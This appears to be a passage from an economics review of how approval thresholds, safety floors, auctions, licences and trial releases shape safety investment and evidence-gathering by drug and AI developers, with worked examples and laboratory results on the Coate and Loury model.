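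After the amendments of 1962, the FDA could set its standard before research began. Henry and Ottaviani show that a regulator that can commit in this way should choose a lower threshold than the one it would otherwise demand. A small reduction barely hurts the regulator, because the original threshold was already close to the one it liked best. The reduction also keeps applicants testing through runs of poor results, when the regulator would most like them to continue, so both sides are better off. The regulator in the previous section also had to accept some systems that it would have preferred to reject once the work was done.

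The more pessimistic the regulator is at the start, the lower the final level of confidence it should commit to requiring for approval. A pessimistic starting point puts the applicant closer to quitting, so the regulator gains more by encouraging it to continue. However, the regulator should never go below the level at which it breaks even, and an applicant with poor enough prospects won't test even at that level.

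The regulator in these results cares only about the people who use the product. Henry and Ottaviani also add up both sides' payoffs, including the cost of research. If research is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, the best arrangement is the first, where the applicant decides when to stop. The regulator ignores the applicant's costs and profits, so it asks for too much evidence and drives away too many good products.

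A regulator that does count those costs may have the opposite reason to be strict. When a successful product is very profitable, companies run trials that are worth a lot to them and little to anyone else. Henry and Ottaviani mention a 2017 report that about 1,000 trials of cancer immunotherapy were competing for too few patients. In such a case the regulator should commit to a higher threshold to discourage testing. Tests of AI systems may need outside evaluators, whose time could be similarly scarce.

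### A threshold that moves with the results

A regulator can do better still if it adjusts the threshold as results come in. In the table above, a developer facing a 95% threshold gives up when confidence falls to 25%, and the regulator gets nothing. If the regulator then lowered the threshold to 90%, the developer would keep testing unless confidence fell to 20%, and about 7% of such developers would still win approval. If the regulator breaks even at 80% confidence, it gains from each of those approvals and loses nothing on the developers that reach 95% under the original threshold.

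McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, proves that the best rule is a gradual version of this. The threshold stays fixed as long as the applicant is willing to continue. Whenever confidence sinks to a new low at which the applicant would quit, the regulator lowers the threshold just enough to keep the applicant going, and never raises it again. Once confidence falls far enough, the regulator prefers to let the applicant quit. As a result, products approved after a long time are more likely to be bad than products approved quickly.

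McClellan gives Alzheimer's drugs as an example. Repeated failures had discouraged companies from running trials, and in 2018 the FDA proposed dropping one of the criteria a trial had to meet. McClellan acknowledges that the parallel is loose, because the failures involved many drugs and his model follows only one.

The best rule changes when the applicant knows something that the regulator doesn't, for instance from early internal tests. The regulator would like to set a lower threshold for applicants with good private news, but then every applicant would claim to have some. McClellan's solution is a fast track with a low threshold for applicants that claim good news. If an applicant's results fall below a set point, it leaves the fast track and faces a higher threshold. An applicant with bad private news expects to fall below that point, so the fast track attracts it less. This is a form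 of screening, because the applicant's choice of track reveals what it knows. The FDA's expedited programmes work similarly, since a drug can lose its place after disappointing trials.

Private knowledge also changes the case for subsidising tests. If the applicant and the regulator know equally little, expensive tests only hurt the regulator, because applicants quit sooner. If applicants know more, McClellan shows that a higher cost can help the regulator, because applicants with poor products are less willing to pay it. The regulator is also better off when applicants know exactly how good their products are than when they know no more than it does, because informed applicants with bad products give up early.

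### When the decision to apply is evidence

A low threshold attracts weak products. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, illustrate this with a company that can pay $10 million for a clinical trial. The trial leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of useless ones, and the company knows which kind it has. If approval brings in $100 million, a useless drug brings in $5 million on average, less than the trial costs. Companies with useless drugs therefore don't run trials, and every approved drug works.

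If approval brings in $1 billion, a useless drug with a 5% chance of approval earns $50 million on average, so applying is profitable. With twenty useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless. The trial is as accurate as before, but companies with useless drugs now enter it. The regulator can keep them out again by cutting a useless drug's chance of approval to 0.5%, which brings its average earnings back down to $5 million.

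The economist Aleksey Tetenov worked out the general rule in 2016. A useless product's chance of passing should be lower than the cost of the trial divided by the reward for approval. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, build on it to put a limit on mistaken approvals. Write C for the cost of a trial, R for the reward and τ for the chance that a useless product passes. An applicant that doesn't expect to lose money must believe that its chance of approval is at least C/R. The chance that its product is useless and passes anyway is at most τ. Among approved products, the share that is useless can therefore be no more than

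τ × R / C.

If a trial costs 1% of the reward and useless products pass 0.25% of the time, at most a quarter of approvals are mistakes. To calculate this limit, the regulator needs to know the cost and the reward, but it needs no prior belief about the applicants. The limit therefore doesn't depend on the belief that drives Coate and Loury's trap.

Lowering the threshold slightly can sharply raise the share of approvals that are mistakes. In one of Bates and colleagues' examples, a trial costs 1, approval pays 100, and only one potential applicant in a hundred has a promising product. While useless products pass less than 1% of the time, only promising applicants apply, and about 3% of approvals are mistakes. Once the pass rate for useless products reaches 1%, everyone applies, and the share of mistakes jumps to 93%. Poor candidates are common in practice too. Bates and colleagues cite an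 estimate that companies abandon 30,000 potential drugs for every one they take into the final phase of trials.

Whether a standard is strict enough depends on how much the product could earn. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates and colleagues calculate how much a company would gain or lose on average by running $50 million of trials on a placebo. If approval requires two successful trials, the placebo passes about once in 1,600 attempts. The company loses $49 million if approval is worth $1 billion, but gains $13 million if it is worth $100 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, the company roughly breaks even at $1 billion and gains $444 million at $10 billion. They note that this second rule is more lenient than the FDA's normal practice.

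These calculations assume that a useless drug, once approved, sells as well as a good one. Insurers, lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation would reduce the useless drug's earnings, so the real threat is probably smaller. An unsafe AI system, however, may be just as useful to customers as a safe one and sell just as well until something goes wrong. The limit on mistaken approvals also assumes that applicants as a group don't lose money, so it might fail for developers whose investors accept years of losses to win a market.

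For AI, the cost of testing could be very low relative to the reward for approval. If a set of safety tests costs $5 million and a release is worth $5 billion, the cost of testing deters an unsafe system's developer from applying only if the system's chance of passing is below one in a thousand.

### Choosing how many tests to run

Bates and colleagues mostly treat the size of the trial as given. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, let the applicant choose it. The applicant knows how effective its product is compared with a baseline, such as the best existing treatment. The regulator announces a p-value threshold. A p-value is the probability that a product no better than the baseline would do at least this well by luck, so a threshold of 1% is stricter than one of 5%. The applicant decides whether to take part and how many samples to collect. It pays a fixed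 cost plus a cost per sample, and earns revenue if the product wins approval:

expected profit = revenue × chance of passing − fixed cost − cost per sample × number of samples.

An applicant whose product is worse than the baseline collects as few samples as it can, because more samples only make that clearer. If the product is better, more samples improve its chances of approval, so the applicant keeps collecting them until the next one would cost more than it is likely to bring in.

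Hossain and colleagues show that there is always a quality cut-off above which developers apply for approval and below which they don't. A stricter threshold raises the cut-off. At one threshold, which they call the critical p-value, the cut-off equals the baseline, so developers apply for every product that deserves approval and for no others. A product that only equals the baseline passes by luck, with a probability equal to the threshold, however many samples the developer collects. The critical p-value is therefore the lowest possible cost of applying divided by the revenue, which is the same as Tetenov's ratio.

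Below the critical p-value, no bad products apply in this model, so a stricter threshold has no mistaken approvals to prevent. It only drives out good products, starting with those just slightly better than the baseline, and makes the remaining ones fail more often. Applicants buy more samples when the threshold gets stricter, but Hossain and colleagues prove that the extra samples never fully offset the stricter threshold. Above the critical p-value, the regulator faces the usual trade-off between approving bad products and losing good ones. Its best threshold may be looser than the critical value but is never stricter.

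### A worked example

Numbers make it easier to see what happens to the total amount of evidence. The following are invented and do not come from Hossain and colleagues, although the profit formula is theirs. Approval is worth $100 million, applying costs $20 million, and each test costs $100,000. An applicant that runs n tests passes with probability

Φ(d√n − z),

where Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal distribution, d measures how far the system beats the baseline, and z is the hurdle set by the threshold (1.645 at 5% and 2.326 at 1%). The strong applicant has d = 0.2 and the weak one has d = 0.1. Both systems are better than the baseline. Each applicant runs the number of tests that gives it the highest expected profit, and withdraws if that profit is negative.

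| p-value threshold | Strong applicant: tests / chance of passing / profit | Weak applicant: tests / chance of passing / profit | Total tests | Gain to a weak applicant from becoming strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 143 / 94% / $60 million | 241 / 76% / $32 million | 384 | $28 million |
| 5% | 230 / 92% / $49 million | 369 / 61% / $4 million | 599 | $45 million |
| 1% | 322 / 90% / $37 million | withdraws | 322 | $37 million |
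| 0.1% | 445 / 87% / $23 million | withdraws | 445 | $23 million |
| 0.001% | withdraws | withdraws | 0 | none |

At a 5% threshold, the weak applicant runs more tests than the strong one, because a small advantage takes more data to prove. The weak applicant makes so little profit that it withdraws once the threshold drops below about 4%, and total testing then falls by more than half. The strong applicant keeps adding tests as the threshold gets stricter. It runs about 630 just before it withdraws at a threshold of roughly 0.002%, which ends all testing. With many applicants of different strengths, the withdrawals would happen at different thresholds, so total testing would change more smoothly.

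The average application grows from 300 tests at the 5% threshold to 322 at 1% and 445 at 0.1%, but the total across all applicants falls from 599 tests at 5% to 322 at 1%. Evidence per applicant can rise while total evidence falls because some developers stop applying.

The pass rate is misleading in the same way. Applicants pass 76% of the time on average at a 5% threshold and 90% at 1%. Half of the good systems no longer apply at the stricter threshold, yet the higher pass rate makes the process look more favorable to them. Hossain and colleagues find the same pattern when the regulator loosens the threshold. The share of good applicants that it rejects can go up, because products with only a slight advantage start to apply and often fail. A regulator that judged its threshold by the complaints of rejected applicants might conclude that loosening it had been a mistake.

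All these thresholds keep out useless systems, at least in this example. A system no better than the baseline passes with a probability equal to the threshold, so the threshold would have to be above 20% for its developer to expect to earn back the $20 million entry cost. By Hossain and colleagues' reasoning, even moving from 20% to 5% only keeps out good systems.

The last column of the table is a reason to doubt that conclusion for AI. Hossain and colleagues treat each product's quality as fixed, but a developer can also spend money on making its system safer. A weak developer would pay up to $28 million to become strong at a threshold of 20%, and up to $45 million at 5%. The stricter threshold makes safety work more valuable, an effect their model leaves out. In this example, the incentive to invest in safety peaks at about 4%, where the weak applicant withdraws and total testing drops.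 It shrinks at stricter thresholds because even strong developers earn less.

### What drug costs suggest

Hossain and colleagues use public figures on drug development to estimate the critical p-value. They take a median fixed cost of about $650 million for cancer drugs and $141 million for cardiovascular drugs, with each trial participant in either field costing roughly $130,000. For vaccines, the median fixed cost is $886 million and each participant costs about $50,000. Revenue from a cancer drug ranges from $1.5 billion to $50 billion.

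Hossain and colleagues find that the critical p-value is close to the usual 5% for a drug with about the median revenue in its category. For cardiovascular drugs, for example, $141 million divided by a median revenue of $3.56 billion is 4%. For a cancer drug that earns $5 billion, the critical value is between 10% and 20%. They conclude that a 5% threshold may be shutting out drugs that work but don't earn much, such as treatments for rare diseases.

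The match with 5% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the FDA usually expects two successful trials. Bates and colleagues calculate that a useless drug has a 0.0625% chance of passing both, one-eightieth of its chance of passing a single test at 5%. If the critical value for a typical drug really is 5%, the FDA's actual standard is far stricter.

The estimate also depends on which costs are included. Hossain and colleagues include research and development in the fixed cost. But a company that has already developed a drug can't recover that money, so only the cost of the trials can discourage it from applying. If the trials cost $50 million, the critical value for the $5 billion cancer drug falls from about 13% to 1%. Similarly, once a developer has trained an AI model, only the cost of the remaining tests can discourage it from applying.

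Finally, a single threshold applies to products with very different revenues. A 5% threshold that is too strict for a drug with modest sales could be too loose for a blockbuster. Hossain and colleagues reply that a useless drug is unlikely to become a blockbuster, since doctors and later studies would expose it. Bates and colleagues recommend setting different thresholds for different products. For AI systems, that would mean a stricter threshold for a model expected to earn more, even if it is no more dangerous.

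### When a higher threshold buys appearances

In the models so far, every applicant reports its results honestly. Henry and Ottaviani say that their conclusions would also hold if the applicant saw the results first and chose what to disclose, but only if the evaluator knew how long the research had lasted. If the evaluator doesn't know this, the applicant can keep testing until it gets a result it likes and hide the rest.

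Suppose each run of a test costs $1 million, approval is worth $100 million, and a developer needs to submit only one passing run. At a threshold of 5%, an unsafe system passes one run in twenty. Each run is therefore worth $5 million on average, so the developer keeps testing until the system passes, which takes an average of 20 runs and $20 million. At a threshold of 2%, it takes an average of 50 runs and $50 million. The stricter threshold more than doubles spending on tests, but every developer still passes eventually, whether or not its system is safe. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of one, and the regulator learns nothing from it at either threshold.

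A much stricter threshold, below 1%, does work in this example, because each run then costs more than it brings in and the developer of the unsafe system gives up. Hossain and colleagues similarly write that a well-chosen threshold discourages selective reporting as long as data are expensive to collect. But automated tests of an AI model can be cheap to repeat. If a run costs $10,000, the threshold has to be below 0.01% to have the same effect. The regulator could instead require developers to register every run in advance, so that it would see 19 failures alongside the one success.

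Bates and colleagues also mention a model of clinical trials, by the economists Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, in which the experimenter secretly takes an action that affects the outcome. In related work, the same three economists show that selective reporting doesn't always harm the evaluator. If a regulator knows that it is seeing the best of ten scores, it should raise its pass mark to allow for that. When the random error in the scores follows a normal distribution, the best of ten varies only about 60% as much as a single score, so it can separate good systems from bad ones more reliably than a single score can. The correction fails if the regulator doesn't know how many runs there were, or if developers with worse systems make more of them.

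Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta study a more direct kind of cheating, in which an applicant can pay to make a bad product look like a good one to the test. Falsification partly defeats itself, because a pass is worth less when more applicants cheat. The best test they find has one failing grade and a range of passing grades. Good products never fail it, although some bad ones pass. A single high pass mark, by contrast, makes the last bit of improvement in a score extremely valuable, so a developer just short of it has the strongest reason to falsify. Whether that developer improves its system or falsifies its report depends on which is cheaper, and a regulator can change that by choosing the tests itself and running them on the finished system.

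## Theory III: models built for AI developers

In the previous two sections, each developer dealt with the regulator alone. But many AI products come from at least two companies, a base developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it for hospitals, law firms or banks. Either company can make the product safer, so a rule for one affects how much safety work the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* and find that a weak minimum safety standard can make products less safe than having no rule.

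### Two developers and one product

In the game, the regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the base developer, the specialist or both. The base developer then builds a model with some level of safety. The specialist can add more safety before it sells the product, and the two share the revenue. If either withdraws, neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing customers pay for. Suppose that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the developers split equally, and that the cost of safety work is the square of the amount. If the base developer builds in b units and the specialist adds a units, then

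base developer's profit = (a + b) − b²

specialist's profit = (a + b) − a².

This example uses Laufer and colleagues' formulas, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Without rules, each developer adds safety until a little more would cost more than it brings in, which happens at 0.5. The product's safety is then 1.0. Each developer receives 1 and spends 0.25, for a profit of 0.75.

| Floor for base developer / specialist | Base developer builds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Profit of base developer / specialist |
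|---|---|---|---|---|
| none / none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| none / 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| none / 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.16 |
| none / 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 / 0 |
| none / 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| 0.6 / 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| 1.0 / 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

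A safety floor of 0.8 that applies only to the specialist lowers the product's safety from 1.0 to 0.8. The base developer stops investing because it knows the specialist will now meet the floor alone. The specialist earns only 0.16 that way, but it would earn nothing if it withdrew. The base developer saves 0.25 in costs and loses only 0.2 in revenue. It couldn't have shifted the work to the specialist without the floor, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.5.

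In this example, a floor that applies only to the specialist has no effect below 0.75 and reduces safety between 0.75 and 1.0. Above 1.0, safety rises with the floor, and the base developer has to contribute just enough to keep the specialist from quitting. Raising the floor from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore makes the product less safe, but raising it from 0.7 to 1.2 makes it safer. Above 4.0, neither developer can make a profit, so nobody builds the product.

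### Rules for both developers

A floor of 0.5 for the base developer prevents the fall in safety, because the base developer then has to do the work it would otherwise leave to the specialist. When the specialist's floor is 0.8, even a floor of about 0.23 for the base developer is enough, because the base developer then saves so little by cutting back that it prefers to keep investing 0.5.

Stricter safety floors for both developers can leave both better off. Without rules, each developer ignores the revenue that its own safety work brings to the other, so both do too little. They could both promise to do more, but once the base developer had done its part, the specialist would earn more by breaking its promise. The base developer can foresee this, so it wouldn't keep its promise either. Floors of 1.0 and 2.0 double the product's safety and raise each developer's profit from 0.75 to 1. Laufer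 and colleagues call such regulation a commitment device. Here the regulator binds the two developers to each other, whereas in Coate and Loury's setting it had to bind itself. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

They prove that, with costs like these, however the developers split the revenue, some weak floor for the specialist lowers safety, as long as each developer gets a share. The range of floors that lower safety depends on the base developer's share. In the example, if the base developer receives 20% of the revenue, only floors between 0.9 and 1.0 lower safety, but if it receives 80%, floors from about 0.61 upwards lower it.

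The table uses an even revenue split. In the first version of the paper, the two developers bargain over the split after they learn the rules and before they invest. In a revised version, Laufer and colleagues treat the split as fixed and use bargaining to check their result. If the developers choose the split that maximizes their joint profit, a floor of 0.8 no longer lowers safety, because the base developer gets just under 40% of the revenue and at that share gains nothing by cutting back. A floor of 0.98 still lowers safety, but only to 0.98. Bargaining narrows the range of harmful floors to roughly 0.88 to 1.0, so safety can fall by at most about 12%.

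The main version of the game also lets both developers invest in performance. Laufer and colleagues show that weak floors can still backfire if both developers would invest in both safety and performance without any rules. If customers paid only for performance, safety would start at zero, so a floor couldn't lower it. That may be closer to the truth for the gravest risks, such as help with building weapons, because most of the people harmed are not customers.

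In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published in Fast Company Middle East, Laufer himself cautions that the model does not measure any existing law. He compares a rule that applies only to specialists to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. He notes that the EU AI Act puts separate duties on companies that provide general-purpose models and on companies that build applications.

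### Specialists that make up the difference

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about weak floors. In its model, a base developer that serves several competing firms first invests in safety, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. Each firm does further safety work of its own, mainly by collecting more training data, and then competes for customers. The firms pay for safety because they bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

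Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm with x units of safety expects accidents to cost it $100/x million, and that each unit of safety work costs $1 million. The firm wants 10 units in total, because each unit up to the tenth saves it more than $1 million. It adds 6 units if the base developer has supplied the equivalent of 4, and all 10 if the base developer has supplied none. A floor of 8 units changes nothing, because the firm would reach 10 anyway.

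A floor of 16 raises safety from 10 to 16 and raises the firm's combined cost of safety work and accidents from $16 million to $18.25 million. If using the AI model saves the firm $30 million in other costs, its gain before the access fee drops from $14 million to $11.75 million. At a floor of about 31, the gain disappears and the firm stops using the model. The base developer may leave the market at a lower floor, because its fee is a share of that gain and may not cover the developer's costs. Tsoy warns that strict rules could slow adoption or drive the base developer out. Strict thresholds drive firms away here through the cost of safety itself, rather than through the cost of tests as in the previous section.

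Tsoy also considers a safety floor for the base developer. The firms respond by doing less safety work themselves, but total safety never falls. A moderate floor can even raise the industry's total profit. The base developer normally invests too little because its safety work saves every firm money, but it gets back only part of those savings in fees. The firms would be willing to pay it to do more, but they negotiate separately and only after it has invested. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy, funded partly by a tax on the firms that benefit, might solve this problem.

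### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their treatment of competition and bargaining. Competition is probably the least important of these, because each firm in Tsoy's model decides how much safety to add regardless of how much its rivals add. A single specialist would therefore make up the difference in the same way.

How costs rise with safety work matters more. In Tsoy's model, each unit costs a firm the same as the last, so the firm aims for a fixed total and does whatever the base developer has left undone. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each additional unit costs the specialist more, so it adds the same 0.5 whatever it receives, and does the base developer's share as well only when a floor requires it. A weak floor therefore gives the base developer a new opportunity to shift work to the specialist in Laufer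 and colleagues' model, whereas firms in Tsoy's model already cover for the base developer without a floor.

The effect of a floor also depends on whether the developers negotiate before or after they invest. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, they agree on the split beforehand, so a base developer that cuts back keeps its percentage and leaves the extra work to the specialist. In Tsoy's, the base developer negotiates after it has invested. If it has invested nothing, the firm in the example gains $10 million from the model instead of $14 million, and the base developer's fee shrinks accordingly. A floor of 16 doesn't change this $4 million difference, so it gives the base developer no reason to cut back.

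Changing the timing removes the fall from Laufer and colleagues' example. Suppose the specialist pays a single fee, negotiated after the base developer has invested, that splits the remaining profit equally. The base developer then builds 0.5 and the specialist adds 1.0, and no floor below 1.5 changes either figure. Tsoy's timing suits a specialist that tries a finished model before signing up for it, while Laufer and colleagues' timing suits a partnership that divides the revenue in advance.

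So the two models differ only about floors that the market already meets. In both, a floor somewhat above that level makes products safer, and a much higher one leaves no product. Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday errors that more training data can reduce and leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the reason most governments give for regulating frontier models.

### Paying for more than the minimum

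A developer that has met a threshold has no reason to exceed it unless its customers pay for extra safety. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the regulator reward extra safety. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model comply, then submits the model. The regulator rejects models below a published threshold and sorts the rest into random pairs. Both developers in a pair may release their models, but the one with the higher compliance score also receives a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval next time. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get back what they spent.

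Suppose that meeting the threshold costs $40 million, approval is worth $100 million and the premium is worth $20 million. With a threshold alone, two identical developers would each spend $40 million. With the premium, neither stops at $40 million, because either could win it by spending slightly more than the other. In the standard solution, each spends a random extra amount between zero and $20 million, or $10 million on average. Together they spend an average of $20 million extra, which equals the premium the regulator pays.

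Bornstein and colleagues report that in their experiments the auction raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a threshold alone. The threshold alone paid no premium, so part of the improvement came from the extra money. The auction also depends on close competition, because a developer far ahead of its rival on safety can win the premium with little extra effort. This could easily happen in an industry with so few frontier developers.

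In this proposal, the regulator itself measures compliance, using its own data, and reduces it to a single score. If developers could inflate that score, the premium would reward them for inflating it as much as possible, whereas an ordinary threshold would give them no reason to inflate it beyond the pass mark.

### Licences that unsafe developers don't want

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the regulator can measure safety accurately. In this model, the regulator sees only how a system behaves on a limited sample of tests. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers a menu of licences, each of which lets a developer earn more if its test results are better. As in the clinical trials that Bates and colleagues studied, the aim is to make applying profitable only for developers with safe systems.

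A regulator might require a system to refuse more than 95% of dangerous requests, test it on 100 requests, and grant a licence worth $1 billion only if it refuses all of them. A system that refuses exactly 95% of dangerous requests has about a 0.592% chance of passing, so applying is worth about $5.92 million to its developer on average. If the entry fee is set at that amount, only developers whose systems refuse more than 95% have an expected profit from applying.

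Singh and colleagues call this the "perfect market outcome", but the term describes who applies, not who wins approval. A developer whose system refuses 96% of dangerous requests meets the requirement and finds it profitable to apply, since a 1.7% chance of $1 billion is worth about $17 million, but it still fails about 98 times out of 100. The scheme also relies on developers knowing how safe their systems are and caring only about average profit.

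Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if, roughly, any random mixture of systems that break the rule also breaks it. Checklists usually don't meet this condition. Suppose a system has to score above 90% on both cybersecurity and biology. One model scores 99% on cybersecurity and 85% on biology, and another scores the reverse. If a developer sends each request to one of the two at random, the combined system scores 92% on both and meets the rule, although neither model does on its own.

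Any set of licences that admits this mixture also admits at least one of the two models. The mixture earns the average of what the two models would earn under the same licence, so if it makes a profit, at least one of them does too. The regulator could refuse the mixture, but then it would also have to refuse an honest single model that scores 92% on both subjects. It could instead enforce an average above 90% across the two subjects, but a model that scores 85% on biology would then qualify. A rule that a system must work well for every group of users has the same problem as the checklist.

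### Mandatory trial release

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) propose that the regulator decide how much evidence a developer has to collect. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the public about the harm their systems do to others, and that the regulator can't observe how optimistic a developer is. Under their proposal, the regulator either approves a system at once or requires a trial with a specified number of users. After the trial, the regulator decides whether to allow full release.

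Suppose a system brings in $10 per user and does either no harm to other people or $30 of harm per user. The regulator thinks the two are equally likely, so it expects $15 of harm per user and would not allow full release. The developer thinks there is only a 20% chance of harm. It would release the system even if it had to pay for the damage, because it would expect to pay $6 per user and keep $4.

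A trial with a tenth of the users does better than either full release or a ban if it reveals whether the system is harmless. The regulator expects the trial to cost society $0.50 per potential user. There is a 50% chance that the trial will show the system is harmless, in which case full release is worth $10 per user. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a larger trial is more likely to give a clear answer but exposes more people to the risk.

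They show that this two-stage policy achieves the best possible result for society, while taxes do not. Under a tax on actual damage, optimistic developers still release too much. A tax on expected damage can correct the decision about full release but may encourage too many trials. Developers who have doubts run small trials voluntarily, so the requirement matters most for confident ones. Finance has a precedent in the UK's 2015 "regulatory sandbox", which lets firms test new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since followed it.

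The proposal is harder to apply to the most dangerous systems. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer can withdraw a system after the trial and that the system then does no further harm. But a developer can't recall a model once others have copied its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A small trial could also fail to reveal the risk of a rare disaster, or could itself cause one.

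### When safety has to be proved

Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy, and Bornstein and colleagues all assume that the regulator can observe safety, so their results are more about investment in safety than investment in evidence. Singh and colleagues and Guerreiro and colleagues deal with evidence but, like Hossain and colleagues, take each system's safety as given. A developer facing an approval threshold has to decide on its investments in safety and evidence together.

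Suppose that the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' game could also pay 0.3 for a polished report that makes any product appear to meet the floor, while customers still pay for actual safety. The specialist uses the report if the base developer leaves the specialist more than about 1.05 units of work, because doing that work would cost more than faking it.

Raising the floor helps at first. When the floor is 1.2, the base developer has to build 0.15 instead of 0.10 to keep the specialist honest, and the product is as safe as the rule requires. The base developer has to build more as the floor rises, but once the floor passes about 2.3, the developer would rather go back to building 0.5. The specialist then adds 0.5 and buys the report. Actual safety drops to 1.0, the same as without any rule, although the product appears to meet the floor. If the regulator could observe safety directly,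 it could raise the floor to 4.0 before the developers gave up.

This happens at a lower floor when the report costs less. The highest floor that works is about 1.9 if the report costs 0.1, and about 1.4 if it costs 0.01. Making faking more expensive therefore lets the regulator set a higher floor.

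## Laboratory experiments on standards, beliefs and investment

The models so far assume that applicants weigh the cost of safety work against a better chance of approval, and that evaluators apply Bayes' rule. Economists have tested both assumptions in experiments where students play workers, employers or researchers for small sums of money. Most of these experiments concern hiring, and several use Coate and Loury's model.

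### Workers who invested too much

In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) put students in the role of workers from a group that employers distrust. A computer played the employers, and at some point a quota required it to promote both groups at the same rate. In some versions, theory predicted that the distrusted group would catch up, and it easily did. In others, theory predicted a patronizing equilibrium, in which the group keeps investing less, but the students invested more than predicted. Carlin and colleagues attribute this to a certainty effect, the tendency to value a sure outcome more than its odds justify.

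In *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013) report a later, similar experiment with 90 students at Deakin University in Melbourne. It gives a better idea of the amounts. In each round, a student saw a random cost between 0 and 100 points and decided whether to invest. A test like the one in Coate and Loury's illustration then gave a pass, an unclear result or a fail. The better job paid 150 points and the ordinary one 50. Apart from practice, the students played 10 rounds under a strict standard, 15 under the quota and 10 after it ended. The instructions called this an "investment game" and didn't mention discrimination.

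If investing raises the chance of the better job by 40 percentage points, a student should invest whenever the cost is below 40 points, which happens about 40% of the time. The table compares such predictions with what the students did. The second column shows the chances the model implies if everyone behaves as predicted.

| Version and stage | Chance of better job if invested / if not | Predicted investment | Observed investment |
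|---|---|---|---|
| "Benign", before quota | 10% / 0% | 10% | 45% |
| "Benign", during quota | 100% / 60% | 40% | 51% |
| "Benign", after quota | 100% / 60% | 40% | 48% |
| "Patronizing", before quota | 10% / 0% | 10% | 41% |
| "Patronizing", during quota | 100% / 80% | 20% | 36% |
| "Patronizing", after quota | 10% / 0% | 10% | 31% |
| "Worsening", before quota | 40% / 0% | 40% | 59% |
| "Worsening", during quota | 100% / 80% | 20% | 46% |
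| "Worsening", after quota | 40% / 0% | 40% | 48% |

Students invested too much at every stage, by 8 to 35 percentage points. They invested less often when the cost was high, but without the sharp cut-off the model predicts.

### The certainty effect

In the "patronizing" version, investing during the quota raises a worker's chance of the better job from 80% to 100%. This gain has the same expected value as a rise from 40% to 60%, but a person subject to the certainty effect will pay more for it because it removes all doubt.

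A developer might behave similarly. Suppose approval is worth $100 million and a regulator guarantees it to anyone who meets a published list of requirements. A developer with an 80% chance of approval anyway should pay up to $20 million to meet the requirements, but might pay $30 million to be sure. A clear and reachable threshold could then produce more safety work than Coate and Loury's model predicts. If the regulator raised the threshold until even a careful developer might fail, this extra investment would disappear.

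The evidence for the effect is weak, though. The abstract of the version published a year later, *Experimenting with affirmative action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008), again reports that students departed from the patronizing equilibrium but no longer mentions certainty. Feltovich and colleagues' figures also fit the explanation badly, because students over-invested most, by 31 and 35 points, when investing gave them only a one-in-ten chance of the better job. People may also overrate small chances, as lottery ticket buyers do.

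Some of the over-investment could be error. Every prediction in the table is 40% or lower, so if students sometimes chose at random, investing half the time when they did, the average would rise in every row. Random choices can't explain the 59%, however. Feltovich and colleagues suggest optimism, a wish to please the experimenter, and the Hawthorne effect, in which people try harder because they are being watched or because something has changed. Investment jumped after five of the six policy changes, and the jumps tended to fade.

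Certainty may also make a problem easier to think through. In Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2017), *Probabilistic States versus Multiple Certainties*, some participants offered a price to one company without knowing whether its value was low or high. Others offered the same price to two companies, one with a low value and one with a high value. The second group was much more likely to use the best strategy. If developers are like this, a clear threshold would help them see which choice benefits them most, and that might lead to more safety work or less.

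### What happened when the standard moved

Feltovich and colleagues' experiment is also a rough test of whether investment rises and then falls as a standard gets stricter. In the "benign" version, the standard is initially so strict that even workers who invest usually miss the better job. The quota relaxes the standard, which in theory should raise investment by 30 percentage points, but investment rose by 6. In the "worsening" version, the quota relaxes a more moderate standard so far that most workers get the better job without investing. Investment fell by 13 points, compared with a predicted fall of 20.

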